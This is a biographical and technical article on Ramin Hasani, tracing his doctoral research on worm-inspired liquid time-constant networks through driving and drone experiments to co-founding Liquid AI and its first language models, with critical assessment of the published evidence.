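# Ramin Hasani: from a doctorate at TU Wien to co-founding Liquid AI

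## Doctoral work at TU Wien, to 2020

Ramin Hasani is a machine learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Liquid AI, a company that builds compact general-purpose AI models. He is best known for liquid neural networks, which he and several colleagues developed during and after his doctorate in Vienna. These small networks are modelled on the nervous system of a worm.

### Background

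A neural network is made of simple numerical units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A plain network has no memory, so for speech, sensor readings and other sequences, engineers long preferred the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state between steps. RNNs are hard to train because training sends corrections back through the sequence and multiplies them at every step, so they tend to either grow very large or shrink to almost nothing. The shrinking, called the vanishing gradient problem, keeps a plain RNN from learning links between distant items. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this problem with gates that control what the state keeps.

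Attention compares each item in a sequence directly with others, without carrying a state from one item to the next. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, depend on attention. Convolution computes each output from only a small window of neighbouring inputs, using the same weights at every position.

Hasani's networks are RNNs that run in continuous time. A differential equation gives the rate at which each neuron's state changes, and a numerical solver adds up many small changes to find the state. A number called the time constant determines how quickly the state responds to its input and how quickly the effect of past inputs fades. With a steady input, a neuron whose time constant is one second moves about 63% of the way to the value where it settles in the first second.

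The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil nematode. Biologists have mapped its whole nervous system and worked out what many of its circuits do. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) put the system at 302 neurons and roughly 8,000 synapses in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*. A modeller can therefore start from a finished wiring diagram, which no one has for a human brain. The layout is also convenient, with signals running from sensory neurons through densely interconnected interneurons to motor neurons.

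### Education and supervision

Hasani seems to have come to Vienna from electronics in Milan. *Control of the Correlation of Spontaneous Neuron Activity* (Hasani, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017) lists him at both Politecnico di Milano and TU Wien, and a TU Wien news item gives him the Italian master's title "Dott. Mag." This suggests he earned his master's in Milan, though neither source names the university that awarded it. The 2017 paper compared rat neurons, grown in four small islands on patterned glass, with simulated silicon neurons in the same layout. In both, the islands fired more synchronously as the researchers added connections between them.

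Hasani began his doctorate in late 2015 or in 2016. His dissertation gives no starting date, but the registration number on its title page contains the digits for a 2015 enrolment in the Austrian system. The earliest paper it draws on dates from 2016, and in the acknowledgements he thanks a colleague for the previous four years.

In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, dated 10 April 2020, Hasani names Radu Grosu as his advisor. Grosu is a professor at TU Wien's Institute of Computer Engineering, where his group studies cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machines. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, was second advisor. The industry advisor was Dieter Haerle of KAI, an Austrian research centre for automotive and industrial electronics. Hasani also thanks Haerle as his supervisor at the chip maker Infineon.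 Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind and Sriram Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado Boulder were the external reviewers. The EU Horizon 2020 project iDev40, the Austrian Research Promotion Agency, TU Wien's informatics department and MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) funded the work, with further support from Infineon, Boeing, Microsoft and Google.

### From analog circuits to a worm's reflex

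The first papers, in 2016 and 2017, were about simulating analog circuits on chips. Simulating a circuit transistor by transistor is slow, so Hasani, Haerle and Grosu, later joined by Christian Baumgartner and Alessio Lomuscio, trained neural networks to imitate the circuit's behaviour. For each pair of one input and one output, they varied only that input and trained a small recurrent network on the result. They then varied all the inputs together and trained a further layer to combine the small networks into each output. Simulation ran seventeen times faster than at transistor level. The designers could also read the model part by part, because they knew which network represented which behaviour of the circuit. Hasani describes this in his dissertation as a gain in interpretability.

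Hasani also simulated worms while he worked on the chips. In 2016 he worked on a formal analysis of the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, the few neurons that make the animal move forward or backward when someone taps its dish. In 2017 he worked on a simulation platform for the worm's nervous system and a model of a simple form of learning. He also contributed to OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the entire animal.

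The same year, Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017) moved from imitating the worm to using its circuit as a controller. In *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, they noticed that the tap reflex resembles a standard control exercise, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, because both require a push one way or the other in response to a disturbance. They kept the circuit's wiring and used a search algorithm to adjust the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its neurons. The algorithm made a random change, ran the simulated cart several times, and averaged the worst runs so that a lucky run would not inflate the score. It kept the change if the score improved. After twelve hours the worm circuit reached the maximum score of 1,000, matching a conventional controller. However, the circuit could take only two variables, and the team chose the pole's angle and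 angular velocity, which left out the cart's position. The cart therefore drifted, though slowly enough that it would have reached the end of its track only after the test was over.

In the 2018 paper, Hasani and colleagues tested the same circuit, now counted as 11 neurons and 28 synapses, on more tasks to see whether the worm's wiring mattered. As a control, they randomly wired ten circuits of the same size and trained them in the same way. The worm circuit had a higher average score than the random ones each time: 866 points against 138 on the pole task, 91.5 against 54 on a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and 2,891 against 1,743 with a simulated running animal. The spreads were wide because the averages included failed training runs.

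The scores were closer when the worm circuit was compared with standard networks trained with two established reinforcement learning methods. On the pole task, the worm circuit scored 1,168.5, and the standard networks scored 1,187.4 and 1,191.2. The worm circuit's score is well above the 866 in the earlier comparison and has a far smaller spread, so it presumably leaves out the failed runs. These results suggest that a very small circuit could match ordinary networks when its training succeeded.

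The team also tested the circuit on a real robot. In simulation, the circuit learned to follow a set parking path (forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop), with a reward at each checkpoint for being close to it. It then drove a wheeled rover along the same kind of path. The rover did not have to find a space or avoid other cars. TU Wien announced the work in a news item, *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the number of neurons as 12, though the paper has 11. The university described the benefit fairly cautiously, saying that scientists can "at least partially" understand which cells cause which effects.

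Mathias Lechner contributed heavily to this work. He was first author of the 2017 pole paper, written while he was at TU Wien. By 2018 he had moved to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, near Vienna. He and Hasani marked their contributions to the robot paper as equal, and did the same for a 2019 paper on controlling mobile and arm robots with worm-like circuits built from small two-neuron patterns. Lechner co-authored the work behind five of the dissertation's six main research chapters, all but the one on analog circuits. In the acknowledgements, Hasani credits him with thousands of hours of collaboration, says the dissertation "would not have been possible" without him, and already calls him a business partner.

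### The liquid time-constant network

In the worm models, unlike in ordinary RNNs, how fast a neuron responds depends on the signals it receives, and this property became the centre of the dissertation. An ordinary network links two neurons by a fixed weight. In the biological model, a synapse behaves more like a valve. The sending neuron's voltage sets how far the valve opens, and the current also depends on the gap between the receiving neuron's voltage V and a target value E that belongs to the synapse. If w is the synapse's full strength and σ, between 0 and 1, is its opening, the current is wσ(E − V). Expanding this gives the term −wσV, which pulls the voltage back towards zero as the neuron's natural leak does. An open synapse therefore drives the neuron towards a target and also makes it respond faster and forget sooner. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal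 Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) named networks with this property liquid time-constant networks (LTCs). An LTC is an RNN defined by differential equations in which each neuron's time constant changes with the input and the state. "Liquid neural network" later became the umbrella name for LTCs and the models derived from them.

The version that most later work cites is in Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. It strips away the electrical constants. Start with a neuron whose state x decays at a rate set by its basic time constant τ while something, S, drives it:

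dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Then let S = f(A − x), where A is a learned target and f is the output of a small neural network that reads the current input and the current states. Collecting the terms in x gives the LTC equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]x + fA

The bracketed term is the rate at which the neuron's state decays. Its inverse, τ/(1 + τf), is the effective time constant. Setting the left side to zero gives the neuron's steady-state value, fA/(1/τ + f).

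Take τ = 1 and A = 1. If the input is weak and f = 0.25, the bracket is 1.25, so the effective time constant is 0.8 and the neuron settles at 0.2. If the input is strong and f = 4, the bracket is 5, the time constant falls to 0.2 and the neuron settles at 0.8. The same neuron has become four times quicker. An older continuous-time RNN, which keeps the time constant fixed and simply adds f, would respond at the same speed in both cases and settle at 0.25 and at 4. (The example holds f still. In a working network f moves all the time, because it depends on the state that it is changing.)

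The example also shows why LTCs are stable. The resting value cannot pass A, however large f becomes. Hasani and colleagues prove more generally that a neuron's state always stays between the lowest and highest of its targets, counting zero as one of them, however large its inputs. They also prove that its time constant never rises above τ or falls below a minimum set by the strength of its incoming connections.

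A computer still has to solve the equation, and the simplest method can make the result unstable. Suppose f = 4 and the solver moves in steps of 0.5 from x = 0. The simplest method multiplies the current rate of change by the step and adds it to x, which gives 2, then −1, then 3.5, moving further each time from the right answer of 0.8. The LTC paper uses a mixed rule that puts the new, still unknown state into the decay term and solves for it, which gives 0.57, 0.73 and 0.78. This takes time, because the solver has to take several such steps for every item of input.

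The 2018 paper proved a universal approximation theorem for LTCs, and the 2020 paper restated it. According to the theorem, an LTC with enough hidden neurons and the right starting state can follow any smooth system without outside input, over any finite stretch of time and within any margin of error. The theorem gives no useful count of the neurons needed and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. The proof also doesn't cover systems with outside input, which a robot's controller receives all the time. The theorem doesn't favour LTCs over other networks, since mathematicians had proved similar theorems for ordinary and continuous-time RNNs decades before. The 2018 proof also relies on connections so weak that the time constant hardly varies, so it makes almost no use of the varying time constant that makes LTCs "liquid".

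Hasani and colleagues accepted that the theorem cannot distinguish between architectures, and they offered a second measure. They fed a circle into networks with random weights and measured the length of the path traced by the neurons' activity. LTCs mostly produced longer and more tangled paths than other continuous-time models. This is evidence of richer behaviour before training, which may not lead to better predictions once the networks are trained.

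The main benchmark comparison covers seven prediction tasks, and each network's results are averaged over five runs. Among the networks compared, a neural ODE uses a neural network to set the rate of change directly. A CT-RNN adds a decay with a fixed time constant, and a CT-GRU is a continuous-time network with gates.

| Task | Measure | LSTM | CT-RNN | Neural ODE | CT-GRU | LTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
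| Hand gestures | accuracy, % | 64.57 | 59.01 | 46.97 | 68.31 | 69.55 |
| Room occupancy | accuracy, % | 93.18 | 94.54 | 90.15 | 91.44 | 94.63 |
| Activity recognition | accuracy, % | 95.85 | 95.73 | 97.26 | 96.16 | 95.67 |
| Handwritten digits, read in sequence | accuracy, % | 98.41 | 96.73 | 97.61 | 98.27 | 97.57 |
| Traffic volume | squared error (lower is better) | 0.169 | 0.224 | 1.512 | 0.389 | 0.099 |
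| Power use | squared error (lower is better) | 0.628 | 0.742 | 1.254 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| Ozone level | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.168 | 0.260 | 0.302 |

LTCs came first on four tasks. Their lead was clear on traffic, where their error was about 40% below the LSTM's. The other three wins were small compared with the variation between runs; the margin for room occupancy was 0.09 percentage points. The LTC came last of the five models on activity recognition, fourth on the digits and third on power use. It did better in further tests, reaching 88.2% accuracy on a second set of human movement data, against 84.6% for the best earlier method, and predicting the motion of a simulated running animal with the lowest error. The LTC was therefore a competitive small network for sequences, and sometimes the best available, but not a general replacement for the LSTM.

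According to the paper, LTCs suffer from vanishing gradients, so they "would not be the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies", and they need more time and memory than simpler continuous-time models. Both limitations matter a good deal when training such a network on long texts.

### Interpretability in the dissertation

In his dissertation, Hasani presents all this work as a contribution to interpretability. He starts from the ordinary sense of the word, in which one model is more interpretable than another if people can better understand its internal workings, decisions and outputs. He then adds other qualities. Causality concerns how changes to parts of the network alter its decisions. Fairness means that decisions do not depend on sensitive features such as gender. Robustness and reliability mean that the system keeps working when its inputs or parameters are disturbed. Usability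 means that the system helps people complete their task, and trust means that they feel confident in deploying it. He finally defines interpretability as the method for investigating whether a model has these qualities.

This definition fails to separate understanding a model from other good qualities the model might have. A rule that refuses a loan to everyone from one district is easy to understand but unfair. Under the dissertation's definition, a test with noisy inputs counts towards interpretability, but a huge network could pass it without anyone being able to explain how. Hasani does have a reason for defining interpretability so broadly. Nobody can test a driving system on every possible input, so engineers look inside it to judge whether it is safe. On that view, understanding is a means to the other qualities, but it would still be clearer to measure it separately from them.

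Some of the evidence concerns understanding in the narrow sense. For the trained worm circuits, the researchers calculated how much each neuron pushed a motor neuron's output up or down in each phase of a task. With only eleven neurons, a person can read through all the results. It is harder to say how much of that clarity comes from the LTC equation and how much from the small number of neurons. The dissertation puts size first among the reasons networks are hard to interpret. Its largest demonstration, a self-driving experiment, also keeps the control network small, with 19 neurons, and uses convolutional layers to process the camera images.

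A second strand of the thesis looks for ways to audit networks that may already be in use. The work first appeared as *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), with Hasani and Alexander Amini of MIT as equal first authors. The method takes each cell out of a trained LSTM, feeds it a sudden step and then a smooth wave, and records features of the response. It then ranks the cells by their likely contribution to the output. The researchers checked the ranking by removing cells and measuring the change in accuracy, using four datasets and networks of 32 to 320 cells. Because the test signals are artificial, the auditor does not need to know what the data mean, which is an advantage over methods that rely on reading text alongside the cells' activity. The drawback is that a cell tested alone no longer receives feedback from its neighbours,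 and the dissertation gives feedback as another reason RNNs are hard to interpret.

According to his MIT CSAIL profile, Hasani received his doctorate with distinction from TU Wien in May 2020, and his dissertation was nominated for that year's TÜV Austria Dissertation Award.

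## Research at MIT and Vanguard, 2020 to 2023

### Posts, collaborators and recognition

Hasani was working with MIT well before he finished his doctorate. In 2018 he co-authored a paper with Daniela Rus and others on using muscle and brain signals to correct a robot. In his dissertation, he thanks colleagues at CSAIL's Distributed Robotics Lab, which suggests that he spent time there, though he gives no dates.

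After his doctorate, Hasani became a postdoctoral associate at CSAIL under Rus and led research on sequential decision-making. In October 2020, IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) listed him as a postdoctoral associate at both TU Wien and CSAIL. He then became a principal AI and machine learning scientist at the investment company Vanguard, while also holding a research affiliation at CSAIL. The MIT CSAIL biography lists the posts in this order but gives no starting dates. It gives only his job title at Vanguard, so it is unclear whether he used liquid networks on financial data there. His research papers from these years list MIT as his address.

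Rus, Hasani's second advisor in Vienna, directs CSAIL and became a MacArthur Fellow in 2002. Alexander Amini, who had worked with Hasani on auditing LSTMs, earned all his degrees at MIT and finished his doctorate in 2022. According to his own page, he specialised in end-to-end control, in which a network turns camera images directly into steering commands, and spent the summer of 2017 with NVIDIA's self-driving team. He also runs MIT's introductory course on deep learning. Mathias Lechner stayed in Austria for his doctorate, which he completed in 2022.

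Hasani does not seem to have won the TÜV Austria award for which he was nominated, since no biography lists him as the winner. In 2022, he and Lechner won the HPC Innovation Excellence Award from Hyperion Research, an analyst firm for high-performance computing. According to Liquid AI, the award was for their joint work on liquid neural networks. Hasani's biographies call him a frequent speaker at TEDx, the independently organised TED events, but name no talks.

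### Steering a car with 19 neurons

The first major publication of this period, *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, came out of the dissertation and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2020. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a network to keep a car in its lane. Convolutional layers reduce each camera image to 32 numbers, called features. A neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparse LTC controller whose wiring follows patterns in the worm's nervous system, turns these features into a steering command. The NCP has 19 neurons (twelve interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron) and 253 synapses.

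The earlier pole-balancing controller copied an actual circuit from the worm, but the NCP uses only the layout. A program connects each neuron to a set number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and randomly makes each synapse excitatory or inhibitory. Only the command neurons feed back into one another.

The network learned from recordings of human drivers to predict the curvature of the path they drove rather than the steering-wheel angle, because the angle for a given bend also depends on speed, tyres and the road surface. The researchers compared the NCP with several other recurrent networks and with a purely convolutional network adapted from a well-known 2016 design. All the recurrent networks had the same convolutional layers in front of them.

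The first test was offline, on about five hours of driving around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather. The team had removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the data. In the dissertation's version of the results, an LSTM with 64 units had the lowest squared error, 3.17, against 3.22 for the NCP and 4.28 for the convolutional network. The error varied by about 4 between parts of the data, so the ranking means little. Replacing the NCP's layered wiring with fully random or complete wiring raised its error to about 5.2. The layout may therefore help, though the error varied just as much in those tests.

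In the second test, the networks controlled a Toyota Prius on a private track at about 16 km/h. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and the team counted a crash. The team had trained the networks on 94 minutes of driving on that same track, because none of the networks trained on public roads could handle its narrow, unmarked lanes. The road test therefore does not support the claim in Hasani's dissertation that NCPs can control a vehicle in "previously unseen environments".

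The team then added random noise to the camera images. At the highest noise level, the typical disturbance to a pixel was more than half the range from black to white. As the noise rose, the NCP went off the road less often than the other networks, and the activity of its neurons changed more smoothly. The LSTM had done best offline but drove badly with noise. Each network drove only two or three laps at each noise level (the dissertation gives both numbers), so the results are good evidence that the networks differ but don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

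Hasani suggests that vanishing gradients, a weakness of LTCs, become an advantage in lane keeping because they lead the network to rely on recent images during training. Lane keeping depends on the last few seconds of road, and a network with a longer memory may pick up accidental patterns from further back. This explanation fits the task, but the experiment did not separate the effect of memory length from the effects of other differences between the networks.

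### How much of the driver people can inspect

Hasani made strong claims about the system's interpretability. In IST Austria's release, he said that the role of every single cell in any driving decision "can be identified", and that this is impossible with larger deep learning models.

The controller is small enough to examine neuron by neuron. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity along the track and found that one interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns, while one command neuron was active on straights and switched off in left turns. They also found that a single combined pattern accounted for 92% of the variation in all the neurons' activity in the NCP, compared with 83% in the convolutional network, 60% in a continuous-time RNN and 51% in the LSTM. A high figure is easier to reach with fewer neurons, but size cannot be the whole reason, since the convolutional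 network reached 83% with 1,100 neurons in the relevant layers.

These plots show when a neuron is active. To explain a decision, an engineer would also need to know what the 32 features from the convolutional front end represent. According to the dissertation, the front end has 79,420 trainable parameters and the controller has 1,065. The controller, which people can inspect neuron by neuron, therefore has about 1.3% of the parameters, and the rest are in an ordinary image-processing network.

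The evidence on which parts of an image the system relies on also comes from the front end. The researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the areas that contribute most to a network's output. The literature often calls these attention maps, but they are unrelated to attention in transformers. The NCP's maps were concentrated on the road near the horizon. The LSTM's mostly highlighted the roadsides and shifted with the light, and the convolutional network's highlighted the roadsides but not the road itself. Since each controller was trained together with its own front end, the comparison suggests that the NCP led the front end to extract better features, although it does not make the front end easier to understand.

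The whole system was also about 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, which had some five million parameters. Sources disagree on how the controllers compare. Yuan (2020), in a news article on the published paper, reports that the NCP's controller was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the continuous-time RNN's. The synapse counts in the dissertation give ratios of 97 and 24, so either the paper measured sparsity differently or someone misplaced a decimal point.

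Hasani and Rus later returned to the problem with Wang, Xiao and other colleagues. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, they used decision trees to identify which factors the neurons of compact controllers respond to. They aimed to quantify interpretability, which the driving study had shown mainly through plots.

### Replacing the solver with a formula

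Speed was the other outstanding problem. The driving NCP ran six solver steps for every camera frame, and training had to pass corrections back through all of them. Harder data may need finer steps. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues set out to remove the solver. Nature Machine Intelligence published the journal version in November 2022.

They started from a single LTC neuron with one input and no connection to itself. To make its equation solvable, they added a term, which gives

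dx/dt = −[1/τ + f](x − A)

This changes the neuron's behaviour. In the original equation the input affects both the neuron's speed and the value where it settles. In the altered one, the neuron always settles at A and the input affects only how fast it gets there. The exact solution is

x(t) = (x₀ − A) exp(−t/τ − F) + A

where x₀ is the starting state and F is the integral of f from the start up to time t. F depends on the entire history of the input, so it has no simple formula in general. The researchers replaced it with an expression that uses only the current input I:

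x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A) exp(−[1/τ + f(I)]t) f(−I) + A

The team proved that the formula's error never exceeds |x₀ − A| exp(−t/τ), which shrinks over time. This guarantee is weak because f is positive, which keeps the true state within that same distance of A, so guessing A at every moment would also satisfy the bound. A practical check is more persuasive. When the team put the parameters of the trained 19-neuron driving network into the formula, the output neuron followed the solver's version with a mean squared error of 0.006.

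The formula was still hard to train, since the exponential drops to zero so quickly that gradients vanish. The researchers therefore used it as a template for a new model, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). They swapped the exponential for a sigmoid, σ, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, and replaced the fixed quantities with small neural networks:

x(t) = σ(−f·t) g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] h

Here f, g and h are three outputs of one shared network that takes the input and the current state, and t is the elapsed time. The sigmoid is a gate that mixes g and h, with equal weights at t = 0. With f = 2, the weight on g falls to 12% after one unit of time, and with f = 0.5 it falls only to 38%. So f still acts as a varying time constant, and because h depends on the input, the value where the state settles can vary again.

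A CfC computes its next state in one pass, with about as much computation as an ordinary RNN. Hasani and colleagues report that it is 10 to 100,000 times faster, in both training and use, than networks that need a differential-equation solver. This range does not apply to LSTMs, which do not need a solver.

### Later corrections and comparisons

A CfC is a gated recurrent network whose design comes from an approximate solution to a modified version of the LTC equation, so strictly speaking it does not solve the LTC equation itself. In their survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) credit Cantini and colleagues with an exact closed form for LTCs and a recursive algorithm that computes it efficiently to any desired precision. The CfC is still fast, but it can no longer be described as the only way to avoid the solver.

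In an electrical model of a neuron, resistance determines how easily current leaks away, and capacitance determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. An LTC varies only the resistance. Another group developed the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance network, which varies both with the neuron's state. According to Razzaq and colleagues, this damps unwanted oscillations and improves accuracy.

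Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared the CfC with the LSTM on four tasks in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*. The CfC was slightly more accurate on digits filmed by an event camera, which records changes in brightness (99.38% against 99.13%). The LSTM was more accurate on sketches (97.01% against 95.77%). It also misread fewer handwritten characters (10.9% against 12.4%), though the LSTM used for handwriting was nearly twice as large as the CfC.

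The CfC's best results came when the researchers deleted part of the input after training. With 30% of the event-camera data missing, the CfC kept 91.8% accuracy, while the LSTM fell to 77.5%. On sketches, the LSTM was more accurate with 30% of the data missing. The CfC was more accurate with 70% missing, but both models were then below 25% accuracy.

In predicting sepsis in intensive care, the larger of two CfCs raised 2 false alarms and the LSTM raised 151, but the CfC found only 10% of the sepsis cases, against 22% for the LSTM. Thu and colleagues present the CfC as the safer choice because staff learn to ignore alarms that are constantly false. A model can always cut false alarms by raising fewer alarms, though, so a fair comparison would set both models to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be due to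 chance. The CfC looks like a reasonable alternative to the LSTM, with a possible advantage when data are missing.

### Flying drones in unfamiliar places

The driving study had tested the networks on a road used in their training. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, published in Science Robotics in April 2023, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained networks to fly a quadcopter to a target using only its camera, then tested whether they could do this in a new place. Hasani was one of four equal first contributors and the corresponding author.

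A human pilot recorded the training flights in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. The team varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, and added artificial flights by zooming in on single photographs until the target filled the centre. No one labelled the target or specified the task for the network. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred for 10 seconds.

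Each of six networks made 40 flights in each of four places. Two of the places were in the woods, one was a lawn on the MIT campus and one was a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. Besides the LSTM, the comparison networks were two that combine recurrence with a neural ODE (GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN) and one that applies convolution over time (TCN). The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

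| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CfC and the LSTM performed about equally in the woods, but the CfC did better in unfamiliar places. It made 36 successful flights on the lawn to the LSTM's 25, and 27 on the patio to the LSTM's 11. The NCP did well on the patio but slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. Chahine and colleagues say that only liquid networks, in both their solver-based and closed-form versions, show this level of robustness, but the lawn results support that claim only for the CfC.

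Further tests mostly favoured the CfC too. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, it reached the chair in nine of ten flights, compared with five for the NCP and none for the LSTM. It completed 14 of 20 courses with three chairs in a row (70%), compared with 30% for the LSTM, and followed a moving chair past 8.8 checkpoints on average, compared with 5.8. In the three-chair courses, a fixed program took over at each chair and moved the drone on, so the network only had to find and approach the next one.

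The networks also had clear limits in these tests. On the patio, even the best one failed on about one flight in three. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice in ten attempts. Covering half the chair cut the CfC's success rate on the lawn to about 60%, roughly the NCP's level. The team compared only small networks, reasoning that large models need too much computing power to run on a drone, so the study can't show how a large pretrained vision model would have done.

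Chahine and colleagues attribute the results to the networks' ability to capture causality. Vorbach, Hasani and others had earlier proved that LTCs can represent the effects of interventions on a system, and the drone team argues that this helps liquid networks focus on the target and ignore the background. The flights are consistent with that explanation but do not test it directly. The proof concerns the LTC equation, which the NCP uses. The CfC only approximates that equation, yet it performed better at both urban sites, so something else in its design, perhaps easier training, may account for part of its lead.

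### Liquid-S4 and longer sequences

All these controllers needed only a short memory. Text requires a longer one, because a word may depend on something hundreds or thousands of words earlier, and a network that handles one item at a time is slow to train on that much text. CfCs avoided the solver's heavy computation, but they still processed each sequence in order.

Liquid-S4, which Hasani and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, built instead on S4, a state-space model, which is a type of sequence model from control theory. S4's state changes according to a linear equation, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input and A and B are matrices learned in training. The initial A comes from a mathematical method for compressing a long history into a small state, which gives S4 a long memory. Because the equation is linear and A stays fixed throughout a sequence, a computer can calculate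 many steps in parallel, whereas it has to calculate an LTC's steps one at a time.

S4's drawback is that it treats its stored past the same way whatever the input. Liquid-S4 brings back the central idea of the LTC by letting the input alter how the state evolves. According to Razzaq and colleagues, it still allows efficient parallel computation. Mamba, a later state-space model from another group, used a different method to make its dynamics depend on the input and became much better known in language modelling.

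Liquid-S4 kept a state whose dynamics depend on the input, now in a form that could train on long sequences. It dropped most of the biology, including the worm-like wiring and the model of a synapse. Its neurons could not be interpreted one by one, unlike those of the driving controller.

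## Co-founding Liquid AI and its first funding, 2023 to 2024

### Founders and seed money

Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 (in March, according to the Boston Globe) and announced it on 6 December. In its launch statement, Liquid AI (2023) called itself an MIT spin-off because all four founders came from CSAIL, although the research had begun at TU Wien. The company planned to build foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

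Hasani became chief executive, Lechner chief technology officer and Amini chief scientific officer. Rus was a co-founder without an executive title and continued to direct CSAIL. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $37.6M to build 'liquid' neural networks* (2023), published on the day of the launch, mistakenly named Rus as chief executive. The launch statement gives no titles, but Liquid AI's website and Hasani's MIT CSAIL biography, last updated on 27 December 2023, both list him as CEO. McKay's *MIT Spinoff Plans to Build New Generation of AI Models with Liquid*, published in launch week, also gives the correct roles.

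The company had twelve employees at the time. It reported raising $37.6 million in its seed round, a start-up's first sizeable investment. Its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2023), gives $37.5 million and a valuation of $303 million. According to McKay, the valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought about an eighth of the company. OSS Capital and PagsGroup, the family office of the financier Stephen Pagliuca, led the round. Samsung Next, the WordPress developer Automattic, Latham & Watkins, and founders of Shopify, GitHub and Red Hat also invested. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD to build a new type* (2024) put the seed funding for 2023 at $46.6 million. The extra $9 million probably came from investments outside the announced round.

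### Hasani's case for smaller models

Hasani presented Liquid AI's models as cheaper, more reliable and easier to explain than other large AI models. He told TechCrunch that "accountability and safety of large AI models is of paramount importance". He told the Boston Globe that the company's models would offer "the same capabilities with a much smaller representation", at a fraction of the cost of generative AI and with a much lower carbon footprint.

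These promises all depend on the network being small. A network with fewer neurons needs less computation, so it costs less and uses less energy. People can also trace a decision more easily through a few neurons than through millions, which helps them check it and hold someone responsible for it.

Each step of this argument had some support from the founders' experiments with small control networks. The 19-neuron driving controller was small enough for the researchers to examine every neuron, and the drone study had shown that compact liquid networks could work in unfamiliar places. But steering a car means producing one number from a camera image, while a general-purpose model needs a great many parameters to store facts about thousands of subjects. The smallest language model that Liquid AI released in 2024 had more than a million times as many parameters as the driving controller. Nobody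 can examine a network of that size neuron by neuron. At the launch, the promises of explainable general-purpose models and of equal capability at a much smaller size were therefore extrapolations. The company gave no measurements of cost or carbon in its launch statement.

The founders had a published model, Liquid-S4, that could train on long sequences. In McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani later described the founding as a move "from predictive AI to generative AI". Liquid-S4 was the closest published step in that direction. However, the evidence for explainability came from the small driving controller, and no published model was both easy to inspect and able to handle long sequences.

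Investors and journalists also overstated the adaptability of the published networks. Pagliuca said that the technology "remains adaptable beyond training", and SiliconANGLE reported that the networks could modify their own architecture. An LTC's weights and wiring stay fixed after training. It can react differently to a sudden bend and a gentle one, but it doesn't learn from either.

McKay reports that Liquid AI's early plans included letting customers build their own liquid networks, and that the company named electric grids, medical data, financial transactions and weather forecasting as possible uses. Most of these involve measurements over time, the kind of data on which Hasani and his colleagues had tested LTCs.

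### The first liquid foundation models

Liquid AI released its first general-purpose models, which it called liquid foundation models (LFMs), on 30 September 2024. All three were language models. LFM-1B had 1.3 billion parameters and LFM-3B had 3.1 billion; the company aimed both at phones and other devices with little memory. LFM-40B had 40.3 billion parameters but used only 12 billion at a time, because it was a mixture of experts, a network that runs only some of its parts for any given piece of text.

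*Liquid Foundation Models* compares Liquid AI's LFMs with other models on five standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, ARC-C covers school science, and GSM8K covers school mathematics. The table gives the company's own results, in per cent, for each LFM and one prominent rival.

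| Test | LFM-1B | Llama 3.2 (1.2B) | LFM-3B | Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | LFM-40B | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.55 | 45.46 | 66.16 | 68.91 | 78.76 | 82.25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.65 | 19.41 | 38.41 | 38.31 | 55.63 | 52.89 |
| HellaSwag | 67.28 | 59.72 | 78.48 | 78.84 | 82.07 | 86.40 |
| ARC-C | 54.95 | 41.30 | 63.99 | 64.51 | 67.24 | 70.39 |
| GSM8K | 55.34 | 33.36 | 70.28 | 79.15 | 76.04 | 88.10 |

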